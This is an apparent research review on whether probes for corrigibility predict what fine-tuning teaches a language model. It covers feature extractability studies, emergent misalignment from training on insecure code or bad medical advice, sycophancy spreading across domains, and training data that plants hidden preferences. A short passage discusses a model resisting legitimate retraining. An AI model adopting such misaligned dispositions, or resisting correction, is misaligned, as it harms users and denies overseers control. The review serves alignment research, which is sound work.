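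Lovering and colleagues first tested a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The competing feature was always the presence of the number 2, and they paired it with four target features that varied widely in difficulty.

| Target feature | Code length of target (kilobits) | Code length of rival (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
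| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 176 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| It has two equal neighbours | 242 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| Its first and last numbers are equal | 398 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

Each training set had 200,000 sequences, so sending the yes-or-no labels uncompressed takes 200 kilobits. Two of the codes are longer than that because, according to Lovering and colleagues, the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and then predicted the next ones badly. The largest figures therefore indicate little more than that a feature is very hard to learn.

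In the first row, the discriminating rate is 0.1%, so 200 of the 200,000 sequences contain a 2 but no 1. A network that relied on the 2 would still be right on 99.9% of its training data. The network nevertheless made no errors on new discriminating cases, so it had learned to ignore the 2. In the last row, the ratio is 0.37 / 398, or about 0.001, and the network failed to learn the target rule even when the competing feature gave the wrong answer on a large share of the training set.

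### Twenty grammar datasets

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned four pretrained language models, along with a simpler network built on fixed word vectors, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the target feature was subject-verb agreement and the rival was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" gives a discriminating example, because the sentence becomes ungrammatical but still has the singular noun "lawyer" before the verb. Other rivals included sentence length, tense and particular words.

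The experiment used 20 such datasets, each starting with 2,000 examples. For each one, the researchers raised the discriminating rate from zero to 50% in steps and recorded the lowest rate at which the model's test F-score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, passed 0.99. They then compared that rate with the code lengths.

| Model | Correlation of evidence needed with relative extractability | Correlation with the target's code length alone |
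| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 |

These are rank correlations. Those for the ratio are negative because a model needs less evidence to learn a more extractable target. The right-hand column matters most for the inference about corrigibility because it uses information about only the intended concept, not its rival. In RoBERTa and GPT-2, that information barely predicted how much evidence the model needed.

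The rival feature's extractability was a better predictor on its own. When Lovering and colleagues replaced code length with a similar measure, the area under the loss curve, the rival's score had a correlation of −0.62 with the evidence needed in BERT and −0.72 in RoBERTa, about as strong as the ratio's. This may partly reflect the choice of datasets, since a quantity that varies little across 20 feature pairs can't predict much. In most cases, though, comparing the two features predicted the evidence needed better than the extractability of either one alone.

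The results also give some support to inferring trainability from decodability. When the target feature was clearly easier to extract than the rival, models used it even if no training examples distinguished the two, so pretraining had in effect determined which feature they would use.

BERT and T5 scored above 99% on every target feature when the researchers tested it in isolation. In the bad cases, the model was able to learn the target feature, but an easier feature kept it from doing so.

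### The predictor was not a frozen probe

Lovering and colleagues let all of the model's weights change while they measured code length. Their score therefore reflects how quickly a whole network can learn to detect a feature, not what a linear probe can read from a frozen network.

The word-overlap case suggests that the difference is large. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) fitted a linear probe to the summary vector that pretrained BERT computes for a pair of sentences. The probe detected full word overlap with 77% accuracy, compared with 60% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Earlier probes for semantic roles had scored over 90%. The probes and data were too different for a strict comparison, but the published probe scores would have led to the prediction that fine-tuned BERT would rely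 on semantic roles, and it relied on overlap instead.

In the grammar datasets, measuring relative extractability also partly tested the fine-tuning it was meant to predict. Sentences with only the target feature were hard to generate, so Lovering and colleagues measured the target's code length by training the model to separate discriminating examples from examples with both features. A fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction to pass the test. This overlap makes the measure more useful for predicting fine-tuning results but less informative about what we can learn from a frozen representation.

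Training all the weights can also damage good pretrained features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of image models with training only a linear classifier on frozen features. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on the kinds of image used in training (85% against 83%) but less accurate on unfamiliar kinds (59% against 66%).

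"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" explains why fine-tuning a whole network can work less well than a linear probe on unfamiliar inputs. Gradient descent changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data, as the paper proves for a two-layer linear network. The final layer adapts to the changed features and then misclassifies unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed much less. Training the linear classifier first and then the whole network largely fixed the problem. The effect depends on good pretrained features and a large shift in the data, so it isn't a general argument against fine-tuning. But even if a corrigibility probe transfers well to new situations, a model fine-tuned from the same activations may not.

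### Whether extractability is a cause

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link between extractability and use. Something else about a feature, such as how often the model relied on it during pretraining, could produce both. They suggest changing a feature's extractability with an intermediate round of training to see whether fine-tuning turns out differently.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly how pretraining affects which features a very simple kind of network relies on after fine-tuning. Each input feature has its own weights in two layers, and their products determine the feature's coefficient in the output. The researchers pretrain the network on one task, reset its output layer, and then train it on a second task. Among all solutions that fit the new data, gradient descent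 converges to the one with the lowest total penalty, and a feature's penalty is smaller if pretraining gave it a larger coefficient.

Suppose corrigibility and pleasing the user are two input features that always have the same value in the fine-tuning data. The data then fix only the sum of their coefficients. If both layers started pretraining at the same scale and the output weights restart at zero, the theorem implies that each feature's share of the sum is proportional to

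c × (1 + √(1 + (β / c)²))

where β is the feature's coefficient after pretraining and c is the scale of the weights before pretraining. Let β be 3 for pleasing the user and 0 for corrigibility. With c = 1, the two quantities are 4.16 and 2, so pleasing the user gets 68% of the total. With c = 0.01 it gets more than 99%, and with c = 100 the split is almost exactly even.

A linear probe would read both features perfectly in all three networks, and the networks would behave identically before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning them on the same data gives three different results. Anguita and colleagues found that the starting scale also affected generalisation in image networks and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Nobody can apply the formula to a large language model, but it shows that neither decodability nor current behaviour has to determine what fine-tuning will select.

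### A rule that the discriminating examples leave standing

The training sets in these experiments had no examples with the target feature alone. The rules "the target is present" and "the target and the rival are both present" therefore give every training example the same label, whatever the discriminating rate. In the number sequences, networks eventually learned even the hard targets when a 2 was also present, but not when the 2 was absent.

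The grammar tests also had no sentences with the target feature but not the rival. A model that passed the 0.99 threshold no longer treated the rival alone as sufficient, but it may still have required both features. Passing therefore does not show that the model relied on the target alone.

A corrigibility dataset could easily have the same gap. Suppose a developer adds examples in which the assistant pleases the user while evading a correction, and marks them as failures. The model could learn to support correction only when doing so also pleases the user. To exclude that rule, the developer needs rewarded examples in which the assistant supports a correction even though this displeases the user.

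### The same test with rewards

Developers often shape an assistant's behaviour with reinforcement learning, which scores what the model writes instead of showing it the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning on GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a second model scored how positive each continuation was. GPT-2 earned reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature, and for negative text if it did not.

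The researchers put most of the features into short prefixes. In one task the target was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the rival was an initial "A". "A film review:" has both, "Movie review:" has neither, and "A movie review:" is the discriminating case. With no discriminating prompts in training, the reward on prompts where the features came apart was higher for tasks with more extractable targets. When the target was easier to extract than the rival, models did well on discriminating prompts at every evidence rate. The harder targets needed more:

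| Target feature | Competing feature | Relative extractability | Discriminating rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Film", not "movie" | Initial "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| A high rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| An even number of spaces | An initial dash | 0.19 | 0.5 |

At these rates, about 250, 1,230 and 12,300 of the 24,576 training prompts are discriminating. The order fits the hypothesis, but there are only three tasks. The first two ratios are also within measurement error of each other (each is uncertain by about 0.05), so extractability may not explain the fivefold difference in evidence between those two tasks.

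The third row probably doesn't show adoption. The target is a parity rule, which is hard to learn from averages. At a rate of 0.5, the model earned high reward on discriminating prompts, but its reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to always write negative text. That policy is right for three quarters of the training prompts at this rate, including every discriminating one, and requires no knowledge of the target.

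On prompts with only the target feature, more evidence against the rival feature clearly helped in the rating task. In most of the other tasks, the model did not learn how to respond to these prompts. Cruz and colleagues think it may have learned a separate response for each kind of training prompt.

They also discarded runs in which the trained model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature, because they judged that training had not converged. They argue that this matches normal practice, since developers keep only models that improved. The correlations therefore describe only successful runs. The filter also wouldn't protect a developer against a model that learned the wrong concept, because such a model still earns high reward on prompts with neither feature.

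Reinforcement learning may need more evidence overall than supervised learning. In a version of the number task, a 15-million-parameter transformer earned over 90% of the maximum reward at a discriminating rate of 0.1 when the target and rival were equally extractable. Lovering and colleagues' network needed a rate of only 0.001 for its easiest target. The networks and tasks differ too much for the factor of 100 to be reliable, but a score for a whole output carries less information than a correct label.

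### Rare conflicts and earlier goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why the discriminating rate matters so much in reinforcement learning. It proves that training for the highest average reward can produce a proxy goal when the situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. For example, an agent that should go to the cheese may learn to go to the corner, where the cheese usually is. If it therefore gets no reward in one situation out of a thousand, its average reward is only 0.1% below the best possible, which is easily within the error that training leaves.

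The paper proposes minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward in a situation. A situation with a total loss then counts fully, however rare it is. The paper proves that approximately solving this problem prevents the failure. In its experiments, current training methods based on this idea did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal. For corrigibility, the approach would still require training situations in which corrigibility and its rival conflict.

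The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small image-processing agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Nothing in that training showed whether the colour or the shape earned the reward. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects into new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

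Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Their choices were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the preferred object in 90% of the other pairs. These preferences are closer to a goal than a sentence label is, because the agents kept choosing by the same features in mazes unlike the ones they were trained in.

Of the 108 agents in this part of the study, 96 learned a second goal. Preferences from the first stage persisted. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened it, and the agent valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

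If something similar happens in language models, a developer who first rewards agreeableness and then rewards agreeable acceptance of correction may mostly get more agreeableness. The agents were tiny and had no language, so this is only a reason to test whether the order of training matters.

### Newer and better-trained models

There is reason to expect newer models to do better than BERT and GPT-2. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, after checking that the models could learn each rule separately. The models tended to generalize by the grammatical rule only if they had been pretrained on abundant data, and current models have been pretrained on far more. More pretraining may not help as much with corrigibility, though, because competing features such as agreeableness are rich concepts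 that pretraining presumably helps models represent as well, rather than superficial features that a better model would ignore.

Small recent models still rely on word overlap. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on 10,000 sentence pairs, 99% of which fit the rule that high overlap means "follows". Llama was then 95.8% accurate on new pairs that fit the rule and 81.1% accurate on a balanced set, where overlap was no help. If half of the balanced pairs fit the rule, accuracy on the other half was roughly 66%. Llama had learned much more than overlap from the roughly 100 training pairs that broke the rule, but it still relied heavily on overlap.

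Singh also added artificial cues to film-review sentences. In one experiment, "Speaker 1:" came before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. Linear probes decoded this cue almost perfectly. After training on data in which 99% of sentences had a prefix, Gemma still correctly classified 84.2% of sentences without one. In another experiment, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and Llama's accuracy on unmodified sentences fell to 49.0%. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its probe direction aligns with the direction for the real task, and that decodability alone doesn't predict this.

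The conclusion is plausible, but the two tests are not equally hard. The standard version of this dataset is already in lower case, so every "unmodified" sentence contained the cue for "positive", and a model that always answered "positive" would score about half. The speaker test only removed its cue, the prefix. A model that follows the prefix whenever there is one could still pass, so the test doesn't show which feature the model would use when the two conflict.

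Singh's remedy, which penalizes alignment between the two directions, also raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it helped. Such identical gains are odd enough that the result is worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

### Reducing reliance can make a rival easier to read

The earlier results concern extractability before fine-tuning. Afterwards, a rival can be easier to read in a model that relies on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov showed this with several methods for discouraging known shortcuts. Most of them train a weak model that picks up the shortcut, then reduce the weight of examples that the weak model already gets right. One method multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

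(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 counts for 0.01, while one with p = 0.1 counts for 0.81.

With a small BERT as the weak model, this method raised accuracy on misleading high-overlap pairs from 39% to 74%. The linear probe's accuracy for overlap also rose, from 88.8% to 93.0%, and the overlap labels compressed to about a fifth of their original length instead of a third. Stronger correction made overlap even easier to extract.

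Mendelson and Belinkov found a positive correlation between robustness and the shortcut's extractability in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, each based on six to eight models. On one dataset, though, two methods made the model more robust without making overlap easier to extract. A likely explanation for the correlation is that a model has to detect overlap to discount it. By the same logic, training a model not to confuse corrigibility with agreeableness could make agreeableness more decodable, which wouldn't by itself be a sign that the training had failed.

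### Facts that a model half knows

The evidence that fine-tuning builds on what a model already knows is strongest for individual facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give the identifier codes of medical terms. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. If at least one was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code, even if its usual answer was wrong.

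Of 800 codes in the training set, the model knew 2.8% at the start and had learned 71.9% after 20 passes through the data. It learned 98.4% of the codes for which it had latent knowledge, taking about three passes on average, and 69.7% of the others, taking about 11. Latent knowledge made learning faster and more complete, but the model could memorise most codes without it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 gene-related terms and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. Only 22 of these untrained terms became correct at any point during training, nearly all of them from the roughly 40 terms with latent knowledge. Fine-tuning probably raised the rank of an answer that the model already gave occasionally, rather than teaching it a rule, since the codes are practically arbitrary. Fine-tuning also made the model get 24 of 43 previously known codes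 wrong at some point, and latent knowledge gave no detectable protection against this.

This agrees with the earlier finding that linearly readable factual relations generalise better after fine-tuning. But latent knowledge here is measured from behaviour, not with a probe. An answer appears among 50 samples only if the model gives it enough probability relative to other answers, so the measure already includes a comparison between them.

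### Two models with the same corrigibility score

Suppose corrigibility takes 200 bits to extract in each of two models, and a linear probe for it is 98% accurate in both. Agreeableness takes 800 bits in the first model and 50 in the second, so the relative extractability of corrigibility is 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The experiments on BERT and GPT-2 suggest that the first model might adopt corrigibility over agreeableness with few or no examples that distinguish the two, while the second might need a great many.

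A probe score for corrigibility alone cannot distinguish these two models, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning would lead a model to adopt corrigibility. Even the ratio compares corrigibility with only one competing concept, and another, such as obedience, could be easier to extract than either.

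## Value training in current language models

A language model fine-tuned on thousands of examples of bad medical advice could learn to be harmful only when giving medical advice, or to be harmful in general. Researchers have found a linear direction for each solution in the same model. Ordinary training leads to the general solution, even when it starts from the narrow one.

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, all answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that weren't about programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the result to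 wrong advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

### The narrow solution and the general one

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training tends to produce general misalignment rather than narrow misalignment. After training on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on around 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to around 40% of general ones. Misaligned answers from such models include the claim that doctors should perform unnecessary surgery to earn extra money.

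The 40% figure depends heavily on the test, which used a handful of open-ended questions and another model as the judge. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that such rates vary with the questions, the judge and the threshold, and can count a loss of ability as misalignment. They also found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

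The linear direction for the general solution is a difference of averages between misaligned and aligned answers. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that adding this vector to a normal model made it misaligned, and that removing the direction from a misaligned model's activations restored good behaviour. Models fine-tuned on different bad datasets had nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

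The models also share some of the attention heads that contribute to the misalignment. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between words. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared three versions of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice (medical, financial or sports). They ranked the heads in each version by how much they contributed to the misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Replacing the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version and from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one.

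Soligo's team had much more trouble producing the narrow solution. They tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, and with smaller shares it learned neither behaviour well. General misalignment disappeared entirely only when they cut the bad advice to a twelfth of the data, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

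They therefore penalised changes outside medicine directly. Training minimised

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions differ from the original model's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on that difference. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The simplest version of this narrow solution was a single vector added at one layer, so the narrow behaviour also has a linear direction that gradient descent can find. But when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to the general solution.

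At smaller values of λ, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to show. A corrigibility test based on ordinary answers could miss a competing disposition in the same way.

### Efficiency and stability

The researchers explain the preference with two measures. One is efficiency, which is how low a loss a solution reaches for a given size of change to the model. They measured size by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters that fine-tuning added. They scaled each solution to a range of norms and measured its loss on the training data at each one.

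Stability is how little the training loss rises when noise disturbs the solution. They replaced the parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y has the same norm as x, so does x′, and the noise changes only the direction. With ε = 0.6, the result is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise.

The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, typically at a smaller norm, and the same amount of noise damaged it less. This was true for a single steering vector, a very small set of added weights, and a larger set.

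In the earlier toy model, the activation for pleasing the user is three times as large as the one for corrigibility. The model shows how both measures can favour an unintended concept.

| | Weights set by hand | Weights found by gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| Output when both are positive | 1 | 1 |
| Norm | 1 | 0.32 |
| Output after noise with ε = 0.1 | 1.295 or 0.695 | 0.995 |

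Both sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, but the second, which relies mostly on pleasing the user, has a third of the norm and is hardly affected by noise. But further training in the toy model would not change the hand-set weights, because their loss is already zero. In the medical experiment, the general solution had the lower loss even on medical advice, so gradient descent moved towards it.

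Soligo and colleagues also found that the general direction has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. This would make sense if pretraining had given the broad concept a larger role, but they did no pretraining experiments. In the 2025 talk, they acknowledged that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not validated the measures for prediction. They computed efficiency and stability only after training both solutions, so they were explaining a result they already knew.

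Other attempts to find a better-behaved solution by changing the training process have also failed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell. No run behaved much better on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. They did not test a penalty like the one in the medical experiment.

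### Why the general solution might fit better

When the medical results first appeared online, one reader was puzzled that a model that is harmful everywhere should be better at giving bad medical advice than a model that specialises in it. One suggested explanation was that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and that mistakes in doing so worsen its performance.

Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.8. Its loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 per example. The narrow model gives it a probability of 0.85 on 95% of medical questions, but fails to recognise the other 5% as medical and gives it only 0.01. Its average loss is

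0.95 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 4.61 ≈ 0.38

The narrow model does better on 19 examples out of 20 but still has the higher loss. The reader replied that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that they could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming harmful everywhere. Nobody in the exchange had measured how often the narrow model makes this mistake, so the explanation remains a guess.

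A second reader found the result less surprising because of how the researchers had made the data. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice after being given a short instruction to be subtly harmful. Learning something equivalent to that instruction may be easier than learning to follow it only on medical questions. In this reader's experience, changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary conditional rule. If so, the experiment may show mainly that training tends to produce unconditional behaviour.

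Human-written data can also cause this effect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more general misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Further training may therefore cause part of the effect by weakening a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

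Some also disputed whether the misalignment is really "broad" or "emergent". Soligo replied that this seemed to be a question of definitions, and that the team counted domains by subject matter, such as medicine. A model might group them differently. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) found that features active on misalignment-inducing data lie closer to features for harmful behaviour than features active on other data do. If fine-tuning moves activations a distance *d* along one direction, it also moves them *d* × *c* along any direction whose cosine similarity with the first is *c*. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random did.

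### A broad concept learned from narrow data

This is some of the best evidence available for inferring trainability from decodability. The model learned a broad disposition through a linear direction, from 6,000 examples on one subject. It also learned the broad concept rather than a narrow rule that fit the data more exactly. If the same happened with corrigibility, a few thousand examples of assistants accepting correction in chat might produce a model that accepts correction everywhere.

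But both solutions were linear, so linearity could not have been used to predict which one training would produce. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Some measurement might still have predicted it, but the experts' failure is a reason to be cautious about predicting what a new set of training examples will teach a model.

Other broad concepts, such as agreeableness, can also fit the examples used to train corrigibility. A preference for broad concepts would favour corrigibility over "accept correction in chat", but it would equally favour agreeableness over "agree with the user in chat". The medical experiment compares a broad concept with a narrow version of itself, so it provides little evidence about which of two broad concepts a model will learn when both fit the same examples. Earlier experiments on competing features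 suggest that this depends on how easily the model learns each one.

### How far a trained trait spreads

Once a trait has started to spread, its extent turns out to be fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic in one domain, then measured how often they showed the trait in others. They converted each rate p to Φ⁻¹(p), its position on a bell curve in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In these units, the results lay close to a straight line:

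Φ⁻¹(rate in a new domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

The slope β measures how strongly the trait spreads as the model learns it better. For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fit models of different families and sizes. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn it less well.

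Restricting training to particular layers did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, updating only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and updating only the last three gave 0.37. Suppose α is −0.8 in both cases (an invented figure) and the model gives unsafe advice on 90% of medical questions. A slope of 0.63 then predicts unsafe advice on 50% of home-repair questions, and a slope of 0.37 predicts it on 37%.

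Steering, by contrast, produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the layer where steering works best does not directly explain where training will make a trait spread. So an engineer who finds the best layer for steering corrigibility still doesn't know which layers to train.

Sycophancy generalised across domains more completely than unsafe advice did. Models trained to be sycophantic about law or medicine were sycophantic at about the same rate in other domains, whichever layers the researchers trained. This is a problem for corrigibility because a model that learns to defer to the user instead may do so in every setting. Good generalisation across domains would then not be evidence that the model had learned the right concept.

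The lines also have to be fitted to behaviour measured after fine-tuning. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R-squared was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. This method is useful to a developer who has already trained several models on the trait, but it doesn't use a probe or any other measurement of a frozen model.

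### Training one value and measuring 66

Developers usually want to instil good traits. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested how such traits spread in a much larger experiment, using 66 values drawn from the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They include giving honest feedback on creative work, staying neutral on contested political topics and preferring reversible actions to irreversible ones.

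Liu and colleagues trained four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, one value at a time. They used either supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 example replies that followed the value, or direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 4,000 pairs of replies per value, which trains a model to prefer the better reply in each pair. Existing preference data covered only 49 of the 66 values well enough, so the comparison uses models trained on those 49 and measures each model on all 66.

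To measure the values, they wrote scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. After filtering, 11,188 scenarios remained. A model's alignment with a value is its average score, from 0 to 1, over all the scenarios that involve that value. If the alignment with some value is a before training and a′ afterwards, the generalisation score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the alignment rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

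Suppose training a model to give honest feedback raises its preference for reversible actions from 0.60 to 0.70. The score is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, because training has closed a quarter of the gap between 0.60 and 1. If the preference instead falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25, because training has removed a quarter of the original preference. The score also depends on the starting point, so a smaller rise, from 0.90 to 0.95, scores 0.5.

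Each combination of a model and a training method gives a table of 49 rows and 66 columns, with one score for each pair of values. Liu and colleagues tried to predict these tables from measurements made before value training. For each value, they computed a difference-of-averages direction from replies that followed it and replies that opposed it, then compared the directions by cosine similarity. They also tried several alternatives, including the similarity of the values' written descriptions.

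The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real tables, while written descriptions reached 0.05. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is symmetric, whereas training honesty may affect caution more than training caution affects honesty.

Activations contain some information about how value training will spread, while the text of the values contains almost none. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the pattern unexplained. The results of training a different model predicted the spread much better. Tables from any two models trained by the same method had a rank correlation of at least 0.87. The correlation between a table from supervised fine-tuning and one from DPO was only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same base model. The two methods used different data, and the DPO runs began from a model that had already learned to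 follow instructions, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

These correlations concern pairs of different values, so they test whether values with similar directions tend to change together. Testing whether a more decodable value is easier to instil would require comparing how decodable each value was with how much training on it raised the model's alignment with that value.

Liu and colleagues report that training closed, on average, between 26% and 42% of the gap for the target value, depending on the model and method. This direct effect is clear but well short of reliable adoption, even though the researchers had built a direction for every value before training. However, a score of 1 is an extreme standard, because it requires the model to favor the target value in every conflict with another value.

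Side effects were also large. In one Qwen model trained with DPO, the average score for the target value was 0.33, and the average size of the change in other values was 0.18. The worst case was −0.79, meaning that training on one value reduced the model's alignment with another by 79%.

None of the 66 values is about shutdown or accepting modification by developers. The closest are following the established hierarchy of instructions, following current guidance over guesses about future wishes, and preferring recoverable outcomes. The omission is probably due to how Liu and colleagues chose the values. They started with 211 and removed any that could not be judged from a single exchange, that required tools or special instructions, or whose opposite a model would refuse to write. At least one of these criteria would rule out a test of whether an agent allows a shutdown halfway through a task.

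One value on the list is that the model should reject attempts to redefine its values through psychological manipulation. This might even conflict with corrigibility, because a model that learned it too broadly could also resist legitimate retraining. Adding corrigibility to the table would show whether training on that value makes a model less corrigible.

Values with similar directions also seem more robust when trained together. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into a conversation, had the user ask for more, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models returned more often when the directions of the six values were more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' written descriptions had no clear effect. This mildly supports Harms's worry about mixing corrigibility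 with other goals, although the experiment did not include corrigibility or train any value alone.

### Trait directions across pretraining

If later training selects among characters formed in pretraining, as the persona selection model holds, directions for traits should exist before any fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during its pretraining.

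For each trait, the researchers had the model continue stories about a character with the trait and one with the opposite trait, then took the difference in average activations as the trait's direction. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method only works once the model can write coherent sentences. These early directions still pushed the final chat model's behaviour towards the trait when added to its activations.

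The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, however. This is well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the directions still changed considerably later. The traits also developed at different speeds. Steering towards evil reached its full effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

In Apertus-8B, a second open model, the directions were also present in the first available version, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Most vectors from early in pretraining still worked on the chat model, but the vectors for evil had almost no effect unless they came from late in pretraining.

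Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the traits and later training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. This supports the idea that fine-tuning doesn't have to build a concept from nothing. But the finished chat model also contains usable directions for evil and sycophancy, which its developers did not want it to adopt. Pretraining evidently produces directions for both good and bad traits, so finding a direction early doesn't show whether later training will strengthen it.

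A trait may also have more than one direction. The researchers extracted vectors for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and short narratives. The cosine similarities between these vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector worked on the other formats. The vectors also emphasised different kinds of evil, such as harm for gain or harm for pleasure. Three ways of writing corrigible characters might likewise give three directions that all steer towards accepting correction but differ on harder cases.

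### Forecasts made before training

The most direct way to test a measurement on a frozen model is to use it to predict what fine-tuning will do. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Data to Behavior*, using training sets that give a model a hidden preference, such as for pandas or Ronald Reagan, although no example appears to mention the subject. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the data.

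Their method runs each training example through the original model and averages the activations at the last word or word fragment across examples. It then adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions such as "What is your favourite animal?". The forecast is the share of answers that name a panda. This is a form of steering with a vector computed from the whole training set, without subtracting activations from contrasting examples.

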